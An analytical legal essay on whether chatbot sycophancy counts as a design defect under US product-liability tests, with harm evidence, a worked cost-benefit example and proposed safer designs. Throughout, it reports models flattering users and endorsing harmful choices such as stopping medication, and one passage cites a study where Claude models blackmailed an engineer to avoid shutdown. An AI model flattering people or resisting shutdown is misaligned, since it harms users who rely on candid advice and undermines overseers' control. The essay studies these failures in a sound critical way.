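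Plaintiffs suing over chatbots argue that sycophancy is a design defect under both tests. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defense side, notes that courts had not yet adopted a general theory of what makes a chatbot defective. The tests are much older than chatbots, and most of their details come from accidents with machines.

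### Two tests from a loader accident

California's version came from an accident at a building site in Santa Cruz in 1970. Ray Barker, who had little training, was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift. He was raising lumber on steeply sloping ground when other workers thought the load was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a falling piece of lumber seriously injured him. His experts said the loader needed a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers (arms that reach the ground to steady the machine). The manufacturer's experts said Barker had used the loader on the wrong terrain and a seat belt would have made it harder to escape.

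The trial judge told the jury that a design is defective if it makes a product "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use." The jury found for the manufacturer, and the California Supreme Court reversed. Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, gave two main objections to the instruction. Jurors might think a manufacturer was not liable if its product was no more dangerous than people expected, and "intended use" left out other uses the manufacturer should have foreseen. The court replaced the instruction with the two tests, and a plaintiff can win under either.

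The consumer expectations test is a minimum standard. It comes from the law of warranty, under which offering a product for sale implies that it will do its job safely. A plaintiff can often meet this test with circumstantial evidence, even if nobody can identify exactly what went wrong. That would help a chatbot user who has a transcript but no access to the training records.

But consumers often don't know how safe a product could be, and sometimes they expect very little. In an earlier case, the same court had held that a power mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though anyone could see the hole. The risk-benefit test covers products like that mower. It could matter more to chatbot plaintiffs as sycophancy becomes better known. People who have read that chatbots flatter their users may come to expect it, which would make it harder to prove a defect based on consumer expectations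 alone.

### When expectations are enough

In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California limited the consumer expectations test. A wheel on the plaintiff's Camaro had broken loose in a collision, and the floor under the pedals had crumpled and crushed her ankles. The court held that the trial judge should not have instructed the jury on this test, but the error was harmless and she kept her verdict. Although drivers know that a car should not explode at a stoplight, they do not know how its frame should behave when another car hits it at an odd angle and a disputed speed.

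The consumer expectations test applies only if people's everyday experience of a product lets them conclude that it fell below "minimum safety assumptions." Otherwise the jury has to weigh risks and benefits.

This threshold greatly affects what evidence the jury can hear. When the consumer expectations test applies, the manufacturer cannot use experts to show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Neither side can call experts to say what consumers expect if ordinary jurors already know what minimum safety means. A trial of the medication case under this test could be short. The jury would read the conversation, hear what happened to the user and apply its own sense of how a chatbot should behave. The developer could not defend the design by arguing that most of its users like a warm, encouraging model.

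General Motors wanted the court to abolish the test because consumers know little about complex products and a jury might look at one accident and ignore everyone else who uses the product. The court replied that people do have some legitimate expectations, and that the limits it had set would address the company's other concerns.

The newest published application is the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026). Mallory Harcourt, who was more than eight months pregnant, left her key fob in her new Tesla. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into gear and drove it into her. She relied only on the consumer expectations test, and the trial judge ended the case before the jury could decide it. The appeals court agreed, doubting that ordinary drivers share any minimum assumptions about how a car should respond to a toddler who climbs in and starts it, especially a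 car with no start button and several unfamiliar safety features. It also rejected the argument that her surprise was enough to meet the test, since nearly every injury from a product is unexpected.

Both sides in the medication case could cite decisions that the California Court of Appeal reviewed. Courts have refused to apply the test to a rare side effect of a drug and to unusual allergic reactions. The developer would argue that harmful praise is similar, because most people who receive it are not harmed. The plaintiff could cite a 1982 case in which the California Supreme Court let a bus passenger use the test after she fell because there was no grab bar within reach of her seat. She had no expert, only her own testimony and some photographs, but the purpose of grab bars on buses is common knowledge. Later courts have mostly applied the test to airbags too, one of them because airbags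 had become commonplace. Courts might also come to apply it to chatbots as more jurors use them.

The side effect cases seem less relevant to me than the bus case.

An ordinary person can read a conversation and judge whether the chatbot responded sensibly to someone giving up a prescribed medicine, but cannot tell by looking at a pill what it might do to the liver. *Harcourt* is a more serious problem for the user, because chatbots also have novel features and people use them in many ways. Still, asking a chatbot for advice is a normal use of the product, unlike a toddler driving a car.

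Much would depend on how bad the reply was. Encouraging someone who has just announced a plan to kill themselves is fairly close to a car exploding at a stoplight, but praising someone for giving up hay fever tablets is not. Praise for stopping a prescribed drug falls in between, and a judge might want to know which drug it was and what else the user had said. The user would be wise to plead both tests, since Harcourt pleaded only one and had no alternative when the court rejected it.

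### What people expect of a chatbot's candor

Few people can expect a chatbot to be right every time, but a user might more modestly expect its advice not to change just because they hope for a particular answer. Someone who asks a pharmacist whether to stop a medicine expects the same answer whether they sound eager or reluctant. The evidence is mixed on whether people expect this of chatbots.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) discusses a study in which participants compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 personal dilemmas with those of newspaper advice columnists. They rated ChatGPT's answers as more balanced, empathetic and helpful, but still preferred to take their own problems to a human. This suggests people think well of chatbot advice without fully trusting it. The paper also cites research finding that people who cannot check the quality of advice tend to judge it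 by its fluency and confident tone. This tendency makes a user's reliance on bad advice understandable, but it also helps the developer, because an expectation based on tone is not really based on experience of how safe the product is.

Rane argues that a model's words should be judged by how a reasonable person would understand them, and notes that a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for information its chatbot had made up, which the customer had reasonably believed. No one was injured in that case, however. It is also more reasonable for a passenger to trust an airline's own website than for someone to trust a general chatbot's answers about medicine.

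Developers also influence what people expect, which is a central reason Florida has kept the consumer expectations test. William Aubin supervised construction in Sarasota in the early 1970s and breathed dust from drywall products that he did not know contained Union Carbide's asbestos. He developed an incurable cancer. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict after applying the Third Restatement, which does not treat consumer expectations as an independent test.

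The Florida Supreme Court restored Aubin's judgment of about $6.6 million. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation*, Pariente (2015) reasoned that a manufacturer creates a product's image, which gives people a reason to buy it, so courts should consider the expectations that image produces. On this view, a company that sells a chatbot as a caring companion or a source of health advice raises the standard for its product much more than one that sells the same model for writing code. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot should therefore collect the developer's advertisements as well as its training records.

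*Aubin* does not guarantee that a Florida jury would hear the consumer expectations test in a chatbot case. Faegre Drinker (2020) describes a later case in which the trial judge, at the manufacturer's request, gave the jury only the risk-utility test. The appeals court allowed this for a complex medical device, and a developer would argue that a language model is at least as complex. New Jersey's judges use the consumer expectations test even less. The model jury instruction in New Jersey Courts' *5.40D-1 Design Defect* (1999) limits it to self-evident defects, such as a bicycle whose brakes do not hold.

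### Wade's seven factors

In most states, then, a plaintiff complaining about sycophancy should prepare to argue about risks and benefits. The best-known list of considerations comes from a 1973 article by John Wade, a law school dean. New Jersey Courts' *5.40D-3 Design Defect* (1999) sets out his seven factors, which are roughly as follows:

1. How useful the product is to its users and to the public.
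2. How likely it is to injure someone, and how serious the injury would probably be.
3. Whether a safer substitute could have met the same need.
4. Whether the manufacturer could have removed the danger without making the product less useful or too expensive.
5. Whether users could have avoided the danger by being careful.
6. Whether users would have known about the danger, either from general knowledge or from warnings.
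7. Whether the manufacturer could have spread the cost of injuries by raising its price or buying insurance.

New Jersey judges may consider the last factor but do not give it to the jury. A Philadelphia jury heard the other six in a case about a scaffold platform that collapsed, and awarded the injured worker $2.5 million. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court affirmed the result. Mundy (2023) explained in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* that the manufacturer could not tell the jury its scaffold met industry and government safety standards, because the question was whether the scaffold was safe, not whether the company had been careful. A developer sued in Pennsylvania might therefore be unable to defend its model by showing that the model met an industry standard for sycophancy.

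*Barker* lists fewer factors: how grave the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design is feasible, what that design would cost, and what disadvantages it would have for the product and the consumer. The two lists overlap heavily, but Wade's includes more about users.

Those extra factors mostly favor the plaintiff in a sycophancy case. The fifth factor concerns foreseeable users as a group, not what this particular plaintiff knew. A careful person can keep their fingers away from a saw blade, but it is harder to be careful about agreement because it feels like confirmation that one was right. Knowing that chatbots flatter people may not help much either, since a user still has to recognize flattery in a particular reply about a decision they already favor.

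The New Jersey instruction also describes the risk-utility test as especially suitable for products that work well in some circumstances but are unreasonably dangerous in others. An encouraging chatbot fits that description, because encouragement is probably good for someone learning French but may be dangerous for someone who has decided to stop taking insulin.

### Who has to persuade the jury

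If a jury has heard the evidence on these factors and is still unsure whether an agreeable model does more good than harm, the party with the burden of proof loses.

In California, that burden falls on the developer once the plaintiff has made an initial showing of causation. Tobriner justified this rule on practical grounds, since the evidence about feasibility and cost is technical and the manufacturer has it. The manufacturer must persuade the jury, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The jury can also use hindsight, so a company that took every reasonable precaution could defeat a negligence claim and still lose under this test if its design turned out to be too dangerous.

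The Third Restatement leaves the burden of proof on the plaintiff, who must, among other things, prove a reasonable alternative design. Texas has a similar rule. In *Genie Industries v. Matak*, Chief Justice Hecht wrote that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect unless a safer alternative exists and the product's risks outweigh its utility.

Pariente objected that the Third Restatement can defeat the purpose of strict liability by making it harder to prove than negligence. She also quoted a Pennsylvania court's concern that the rule could exempt new kinds of products, which may have no alternative design to compare them with. This is less of a concern for chatbots than for a unique product, because there are usually earlier versions of the developer's model and competing models to compare them with.

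A narrow exception covers a design so dangerous, and of so little use, that no reasonable person who knew the facts would choose it. A plaintiff could hardly argue that ChatGPT as a whole fits this description. They might argue that its sycophancy alone does, but the developer would then dispute whether the sycophancy is separable from the rest of the model.

Arnold & Porter expects design-defect claims about chatbots to depend on evidence of feasible alternatives. That is right for Texas. In California, a plaintiff would still want such evidence, but the developer would have to explain why a less sycophantic model was not worth building.

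### How much harm sycophancy does

Evidence about harm falls into three groups: how often models flatter people, how flattery affects people's judgment, and how many people end up injured. There is much more evidence on the frequency of flattery than on injuries.

The rates vary widely with the topic and the test. Anthropic, for example, reported 9% overall and 38% for spirituality. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. The comparison with people is useful in court because it gives a jury some idea of what "too agreeable" means, though the people in the comparison may have been too critical.

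Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Because the researchers assigned people to different models, the difference is good evidence that sycophancy changes judgment. But the participants reported only what they intended to do, and becoming surer that you were right in a personal conflict is not the kind of injury that product liability normally covers. A plaintiff in the medication case would have to argue that the same effect occurs in decisions about drugs.

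The evidence on dependence is less direct. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to type or speak to ChatGPT about different kinds of topics for four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so it may be that lonely people simply talk to chatbots more. The experiment also did not compare models that differed in sycophancy, so it cannot show how much of any dependence came from flattery.

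A companion study by OpenAI analyzed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Few of the conversations were emotional, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate number of those. If the harm is similarly concentrated, an average over all users would hide most of it.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.15%, possibly including some of the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

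OpenAI's figures indicate how many vulnerable people are exposed to whatever disposition the model has, and they make it hard for OpenAI to say that it could not have expected such users. They don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because any product with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal, and OpenAI did not say how many would have been in distress without ChatGPT. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to detect and measure.

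The evidence on delusions is weaker still. Much of it consists of case reports, news stories and lawsuits such as the one by Soelberg's estate. A person may spend hundreds of hours with a chatbot because they are already becoming psychotic, so a long transcript full of delusions does not establish whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. Researchers can test whether a model endorses a delusional belief, but they cannot ethically assign patients to a model that does so to measure the effect. Constant agreement plausibly makes some delusions worse, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often, and a jury should be suspicious of any expert who offers a precise one.

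### What agreeableness is worth

To show the benefits, a developer would first point out that people like agreeable models. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

That finding is of limited help to the developer, because the same people had become more certain of themselves and less willing to make up with someone, and they did not notice that the model had served them badly. A preference for a product is usually fair evidence of a benefit, since buyers can judge things like whether a sofa is comfortable, but it is poor evidence if people like the product partly because they mistake its flattery for good advice.

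Comfort is a more convincing benefit. Many users of Replika, a companion app, describe it as a friend and say it has made them less lonely or anxious, according to research that Bertina and Shakeri review. Some people also tell a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to tell a person. This evidence is mostly users' own reports, without a comparison group, but comfort has value even if it comes from software. It could also improve safety, if someone who feels judged by a colder model stops talking about suicidal thoughts altogether.

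The reaction to the loss of GPT-4o is evidence of how much some users value a model's manner. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, many saying they missed GPT-4o's warmth. Within days, the company brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

Both sides could use this episode. The protest shows that users were attached to the model, and a jury might accept that losing it was a real loss. But plaintiffs would describe the same attachment as dependence, which is one of the harms they allege. The 0.1% figure suggests that few users cared enough to keep choosing the old model, although by then most would have had to pay for it. Neither the protest nor the figure shows whether users valued the model's warmth or its sycophancy, since a person can miss a friendly,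 patient model without wanting it to praise their mistakes.

Whether a developer can provide warmth without sycophancy is partly a technical question. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to write more warmly. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. A developer could cite this as evidence that some sycophancy comes with warmth, while a plaintiff could cite it as evidence that the developer should have expected a warm model to be less reliable with sad people, who need reliable answers as much as anyone. The experiment shows that one way of adding warmth has these effects, but other ways might not.

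In New Jersey, a manufacturer has a defense if the harm came from an inherent characteristic of the product that ordinary users would recognize, such as the sharpness of a knife. The state's highest court has held that a characteristic is inherent only if it is essential to the product's central function, not merely desirable. Following a user's instructions is probably essential to a chatbot, while a friendly tone is only desirable. Agreeing with a mistaken medical decision seems neither essential nor desirable.

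### A worked example

Invented numbers for the medication case can show how the weighing works and which facts matter most. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 10,000 of them a year mention that they are stopping a prescribed medicine. Suppose also that 2% of those people (200) would suffer an injury with a candid model, and 3% (300) with a sycophantic one. Sycophancy then causes 100 extra injuries a year, and if each costs $200,000, the total is $20 million.

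Suppose that a safer model would prevent all 100 of these injuries and cost $5 million a year to build. Society would gain $15 million a year, minus whatever users lose if the safer model is less pleasant to talk to. Spread over 100 million users, that gain is 15 cents each. The safer model is therefore worth building unless it makes the chatbot worse by more than 15 cents a year for the average user.

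In general, the limit is:

(injuries prevented × cost per injury − cost of the safer model) ÷ number of users

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as this table shows.

| Assumption | Injuries prevented | Value of preventing them | Limit per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 100 | $20 million | 15 cents |
| Safer model prevents only half the injuries | 50 | $10 million | 5 cents |
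| Safer model prevents only a quarter | 25 | $5 million | 0 cents |
| 100,000 people, not 10,000, mention stopping a medicine | 1,000 | $200 million | $1.95 |

Halving the number of injuries prevented cuts the limit by two-thirds, because the $5 million cost stays the same. If the safer model prevents only a quarter of the injuries, its benefits just cover that cost, and any loss to users would make the total cost exceed the benefits.

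The example counts only injuries from stopping medicines. A model that flatters people about their prescriptions probably flatters them about other dangerous decisions too, and including the resulting injuries would raise the limit. But a more cautious model might talk some people out of stopping a drug that was harming them, and including that harm would lower the limit.

The value that users lose would be the hardest number to find. A developer could give some subscribers a less agreeable model and see how many cancel. But subscribers might cancel because they missed being flattered, and a jury could reasonably give that loss little weight. One expert could easily put the loss at 3 cents and another at 30 cents.

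If the jury cannot tell whether the loss is above or below 15 cents, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer loses in California, where it must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, but wins in Texas, where the burden is on the plaintiff.

### Benefits to many and grave harm to a few

The calculation treats 15 cents of pleasure for each of 100 million people as worth the same as 75 serious injuries, since both come to $15 million. Many people will find that objectionable, and a jury may too. The law does not clearly require jurors to add up benefits and harms this way. *Barker* lists the gravity of the danger separately from its likelihood and does not require jurors to multiply them.

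There is a reasonable argument for adding them up. People often accept small risks of grave harm for modest benefits, as when they drive to a restaurant. In the example, the expected injury cost of sycophancy is 20 cents per user per year ($20 million divided by 100 million users). Someone who enjoys an agreeable chatbot might happily accept that risk. If a design were lawful only when it harmed nobody, manufacturers would become insurers of their products, which Tobriner expressly wanted to avoid.

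The average risk across all users is misleading because all of the danger in the example falls on the 10,000 people who are stopping a medicine. Each of them has an extra 1% chance of a $200,000 injury, an expected cost of $2,000, which none of them would sensibly pay for a friendlier tone. Most of the benefit goes to people who take no medicine or have no plans to stop, and who bear none of the risk. Driving to dinner is different because the driver who takes the risk also gets the benefit.

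The usual design trade-off cases also weigh one risk of injury against another, while a developer defending sycophancy would mostly be weighing injuries against enjoyment. In *Self v. General Motors*, which *Barker* discusses, the jury had to consider that moving a car's fuel tank might have prevented one explosion but created a greater risk in more common accidents. The developer's position would be much stronger if it could prove that an agreeable model also prevents serious harm, for instance by keeping suicidal people in conversation long enough to direct them to help.

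If a safer model would leave each user 30 cents worse off, the agreeable model is the better design on these numbers, and the 100 injured people get nothing under the risk-utility test. Yet charging every user 20 cents more would raise enough to compensate all of them, and users would still be better off than with the safer model. Wade's seventh factor and the reasoning in *Aubin* that manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries from unreasonably dangerous products both reflect this idea. The consumer expectations test could produce that result, because a jury applying it does not weigh the design's benefits against its risks. The objection is that a developer would then pay for injuries from a design that nobody could improve without making users worse off overall.

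This comparison assumes that a safer model would be less pleasant for everyone, which might not be true. If a developer could make the model candid only with people who mention stopping a medicine, the other 99,990,000 users would lose nothing. Only 10,000 people would bear the losses to be weighed against the $15 million gain, so the limit would be $1,500 each instead of 15 cents. The developer would have to argue that praise for deciding to stop a medicine was worth more than $1,500 to the average person in that group.

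## Reasonable alternative designs for a sycophantic model

If a developer could make its chatbot candid about medicines without changing anything else, it would have little excuse for leaving the chatbot sycophantic. In many states, the plaintiff has to prove that such a change was technically feasible.

### What section 2(b) requires

Under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative "renders the product not reasonably safe," as quoted in FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*. The alternative must have been feasible when the seller distributed the product. It must also be safer overall, so a change that would have saved the plaintiff but created an equal danger for someone else does not count. The product must remain useful at a tolerable cost. A Texas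 statute sets similar conditions, including that the safer design not substantially impair the product's utility.

The plaintiff can have an expert explain how the developer could have made the change instead of building a prototype. Consumer expectations still matter. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* lists them among the factors in deciding whether the manufacturer should have adopted the alternative.

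*Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (Twerski and Henderson, 2009), written by the two law professors who drafted the rule, says they based it on Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Under that formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. The professors kept the word "negligence" out of the rule's main text because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability.

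Twerski and Henderson also insist that the comparison stay within one category of product. A plaintiff can argue that a manufacturer should have sold a safer version, but not that the whole category does more harm than good, a theory they say American courts have never accepted. The user in the medication case therefore has to describe a safer chatbot rather than argue that the world would be better off without chatbots.

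The number of states that follow the rule is disputed. Twerski and Henderson report that the "overwhelming majority" let a design claim reach a jury only with plausible proof of an alternative. They were defending their own work, and Bradley (2014) recounts the fierce criticism it drew. One critic thought the requirement contradicted the basic policies of product liability, and another accused the drafters of siding with special interests. Connecticut's highest court rejected the requirement in *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool* (1997), partly because it would force plaintiffs to hire experts even where jurors could infer a defect without them. New Hampshire's highest court did the same in 2001. California, Florida and Minnesota do not require such proof either.

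Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the requirement to show a reasonable alternative design, write in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* that it covers most design cases but not all. One exception is a product that malfunctions in a way that defeats its own purpose. The user might argue that a sycophantic chatbot fits this exception because an adviser that tells people what they hope to hear defeats the purpose of advice. But chatbots also write poems and code, so a judge may doubt that they have a single purpose to defeat.

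The date of distribution is harder to determine for software that changes every few weeks than for a truck that leaves the factory once. Alice Carrier's mother alleges that OpenAI was still updating GPT-4o in the months before her daughter's death. If each update counts as a new distribution, the mother can rely on any technique available by the last update. If only the original release in May 2024 counts, she loses more than a year of research. The first reading seems better, because OpenAI could have included a fix in any of those updates.

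### Changing what training rewards

The most direct alternative is to penalize sycophancy during training. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to the system card, a technical document published with the model, OpenAI scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

On OpenAI's internal test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a drop of 64%. In early measurements on real traffic, the new model was sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, but said GPT-5 had improved in other measurable ways.

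These figures come from the developer, and they do not isolate the effect of the new reward because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other respects. They are still about the best evidence a plaintiff could expect to have, because the developer reduced sycophancy in GPT-4o's successor and hundreds of millions of people kept using the product.

The size of the drop matters because no fix removes sycophancy entirely. Suppose the old model praises a decision like the user's with probability p, and the safer one with probability q. If the safer model would praise only users whom the old one would also have praised, the chance that it would not have praised a user who did receive praise is 1 − q/p. Using OpenAI's test scores for p and q gives 1 − 0.052/0.145, or 64%. If a fix cut the rate by less than half, the user would more likely than not have received the praise anyway. The calculation is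 crude, since the rates for medical decisions could be quite different from the average.

By that standard, OpenAI's results for more serious conversations are mixed, because only one of three reductions in undesirable replies exceeds half. In October 2025, OpenAI asked clinicians to compare an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found 52% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 in conversations about suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance, and 39% fewer in those about psychosis and other severe symptoms.

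Developers can also change the training data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent and test training methods for ten problems, including sycophancy. For sycophancy, the agents worked on a small open model, Qwen3.5-2B, and nearly all their methods had the same basic structure:

1. Ask the model a question without revealing what the user thinks, and keep its answer.
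2. Ask the same question again, with the user's mistaken opinion added.
3. Train the model to give the first answer in the second situation.

No stronger model has to supply the right answers, because the model is learning to repeat what it would have said without the pressure.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score it closed. For example, closing a quarter of the gap would raise a model's score from 60% to 70%. In two runs where the agents had all their tools, the best methods closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap for sycophancy. The top method also beat the original model on a sycophancy test that the agents had never seen.

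The research cost little, at most $960 for five agents working 48 hours at about $4 an hour, not counting the computers that trained the model. The side effects may be a bigger drawback than the expense. The models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten projects, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The sycophancy project was not among those five, but the check for lost abilities could miss a drop of about 11 points.

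Results from a small model are also weak evidence about a commercial one. In a separate, larger-scale test, an agent had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, it reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That score combined all ten problems, so it is weak evidence about sycophancy alone.

None of this work existed when Alice Carrier died in July 2025, but the agents built on an older idea. In August 2023, nine months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google showed that training on simple invented examples made models less sycophantic. In those examples, the user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer. A plaintiff would do better to base a feasibility argument on the 2023 paper and use the 2026 results to explain why the idea works.

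### Training on principles

Another approach is to teach the model why it should be honest, in the hope that it will also be honest in situations nobody anticipated. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested this on Claude models, measuring how often they behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in dilemmas like those in the test reduced its rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. It also improved the model's results on a broader audit, which training on the test-like dilemmas had not done.

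The advice examples partly resemble sycophancy cases, because the user wants to do something questionable and the model has to respond thoughtfully. But Kutasov and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so an expert witness could only guess whether this training would have prevented the praise in the medication case.

Training models to follow written principles may also introduce problems. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared models trained this way with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. None of the trained models was egregiously misaligned, but between 15% and 40.5% of their answers showed subtler problems, compared with 1% for gpt-oss-20b. Some of those answers were tagged as politically sensitive, which may not concern a jury much. The highest rate came from the model whose rules were grounded in values, which counts against the idea that giving a model reasons helps.

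Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly." For example, training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike the training examples.

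A developer would cite this as proof that nobody knows how to remove sycophancy reliably. That argument is fair against a plaintiff who proposes a generally honest model, but weaker against the user in the medication case, who needs to propose only a model that handles one common and dangerous topic better. A narrow fix might even be preferable in court, because it would leave the chatbot's manner unchanged for everyone else.

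The developer's best reply is that the plaintiff is choosing the topic with hindsight. Before the injury, nobody knew whether the next person would stop a medicine, confront a relative or empty a savings account, and a developer cannot write training examples for every bad decision. This seems right for obscure topics, but stopping prescribed medication is not one of them, and Reddit users were complaining about the problem in April 2025.

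### Steering and system prompts

Two other changes don't alter the model's weights. In one, activation steering, researchers record the model's internal activity while it gives sycophantic answers and while it gives candid ones, then take the average difference. Subtracting that difference from the model's activity as it writes should make it less sycophantic. Researchers published a version of this for Llama 2, an open model, in December 2023.

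Steering is imprecise. Work on "persona vectors" in 2025 found that strong steering could reduce sycophancy in two small open models but also lowered their scores on a general knowledge test. Steering during training lowered the scores less. The effects of the pattern that Yang and colleagues found in three open models also varied widely between those models. Steering might become a practical alternative, but a plaintiff would struggle to show that a company could have safely used it on a model with hundreds of millions of users in early 2025.

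Changing the system prompt is far easier, as OpenAI showed with a quick edit in April 2025. Its effect is harder to establish, because OpenAI published no figures for the edit and soon rolled back the model.

Kutasov and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. To produce the examples with better ethical reasoning, they added instructions to the system prompt, collected the model's answers, and removed the instructions before training on the answers. The instructions evidently improved the answers a good deal. But instructions can fail in long conversations, as the user's words come to outnumber them. This alternative could therefore help a plaintiff hurt in a short exchange more than one who had talked to the chatbot for months.

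### Safeguards around the model

Some proposed designs are meant to limit the harm when the model flatters people, rather than prevent all flattery. These designs come up often in the lawsuits, perhaps because they look more like ordinary safety devices.

One reasonable alternative design is to route sensitive conversations to a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some of these conversations to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. It has not published how much harm this prevents. Some users objected that OpenAI switched models without asking them, and routing can help only if the system recognizes the user's distress.

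Recognizing distress is difficult because serious cases are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and about 8 million wrongly, so nearly nine in ten flags would be mistakes. That may be acceptable if a flag only leads to a slower and more careful reply, but it would be much harder to defend if a flag ended the conversation or led to a call to the police.

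The complaint from Tech Justice Law on behalf of Alice Carrier's mother alleges that a reasonable company would have built "hard stops" that end conversations about suicide and self-harm. A hard stop would prevent further sycophantic replies, but it would also leave a suicidal person alone, possibly feeling that even the chatbot had given up on them. When Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive conversations in August 2025, it told them not to do so if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. OpenAI could cite that choice as evidence that a competitor had considered the same question and decided against hard stops.

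Interrupting long sessions is a less drastic design change. OpenAI added reminders to take a break in August 2025, and acknowledged the same month that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That admission makes it easy to justify some limit on session length. But users can dismiss the reminders with a click, and nobody seems to have published evidence that they reduce injuries.

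The effect of limiting memory has been measured better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, so removing the profile should reverse some of that increase. According to Tech Justice Law, OpenAI turned memory on by default and Alice never changed the setting. A version with memory off by default would have cost OpenAI almost nothing to build, though users would have had to repeat themselves.

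The complaint alleges both that memory deepened Alice's dependence and that OpenAI ignored what its systems had stored about her suicidal thoughts. These allegations are in tension, because a chatbot that forgets everything cannot detect that someone has mentioned suicide many times. The plaintiff could reconcile them by proposing a model that uses memory to recognize danger but not to adjust its tone, which is a more complicated design than turning memory off.

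Human-like cues are easier to remove. Tech Justice Law quotes phrases such as "I'm here for you" and alleges that GPT-4o kept inviting Alice to continue the conversation, even in replies that gave her a crisis number. A developer could train or instruct a model not to end its replies this way. Lonely users would probably lose some comfort, and the benefit is plausible but hasn't been measured.

Age checks address a different problem, which is minors' use of chatbots. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to users under 18 in November 2025, and OpenAI began estimating users' ages in 2026 to apply stricter settings to teenagers. Such checks intrude on privacy and sometimes mistake adults for minors. They could matter a great deal in a case like Sewell Setzer's, but Alice Carrier was 24, too old for restrictions on minors to apply.

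Hardly any of these safeguards would have helped the user in the medication case. A plaintiff must propose an alternative that would have reduced the risk of their own injury, so this user must propose a change to the model or its system prompt.

### Does an older or rival model prove feasibility?

A product already on the market is usually persuasive evidence that its design can be built at a reasonable price. Chatbot plaintiffs can point to earlier versions of the same chatbot or to competitors' models.

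An older version shows that the company could produce the safer behavior, but perhaps only in a less capable product. Alice's mother alleges that ChatGPT answered questions about suicide appropriately in March 2024, before GPT-4o existed. OpenAI would reply that nobody wants to give up the newer model's other improvements to get that behavior back. The version OpenAI restored in April 2025 is better evidence, because it was nearly identical to the withdrawn one except in how it treated people. It would be most useful to someone injured during the few days when the withdrawn version was in use.

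It is hard to compare the defendant's model fairly with a rival's. Anthropic's figures for Claude and OpenAI's for GPT-4o come from different conversations and tests. An expert would have to send the same messages to the versions of both models that existed at the time of the injury. Even a clear difference might have come from training data that the defendant did not own.

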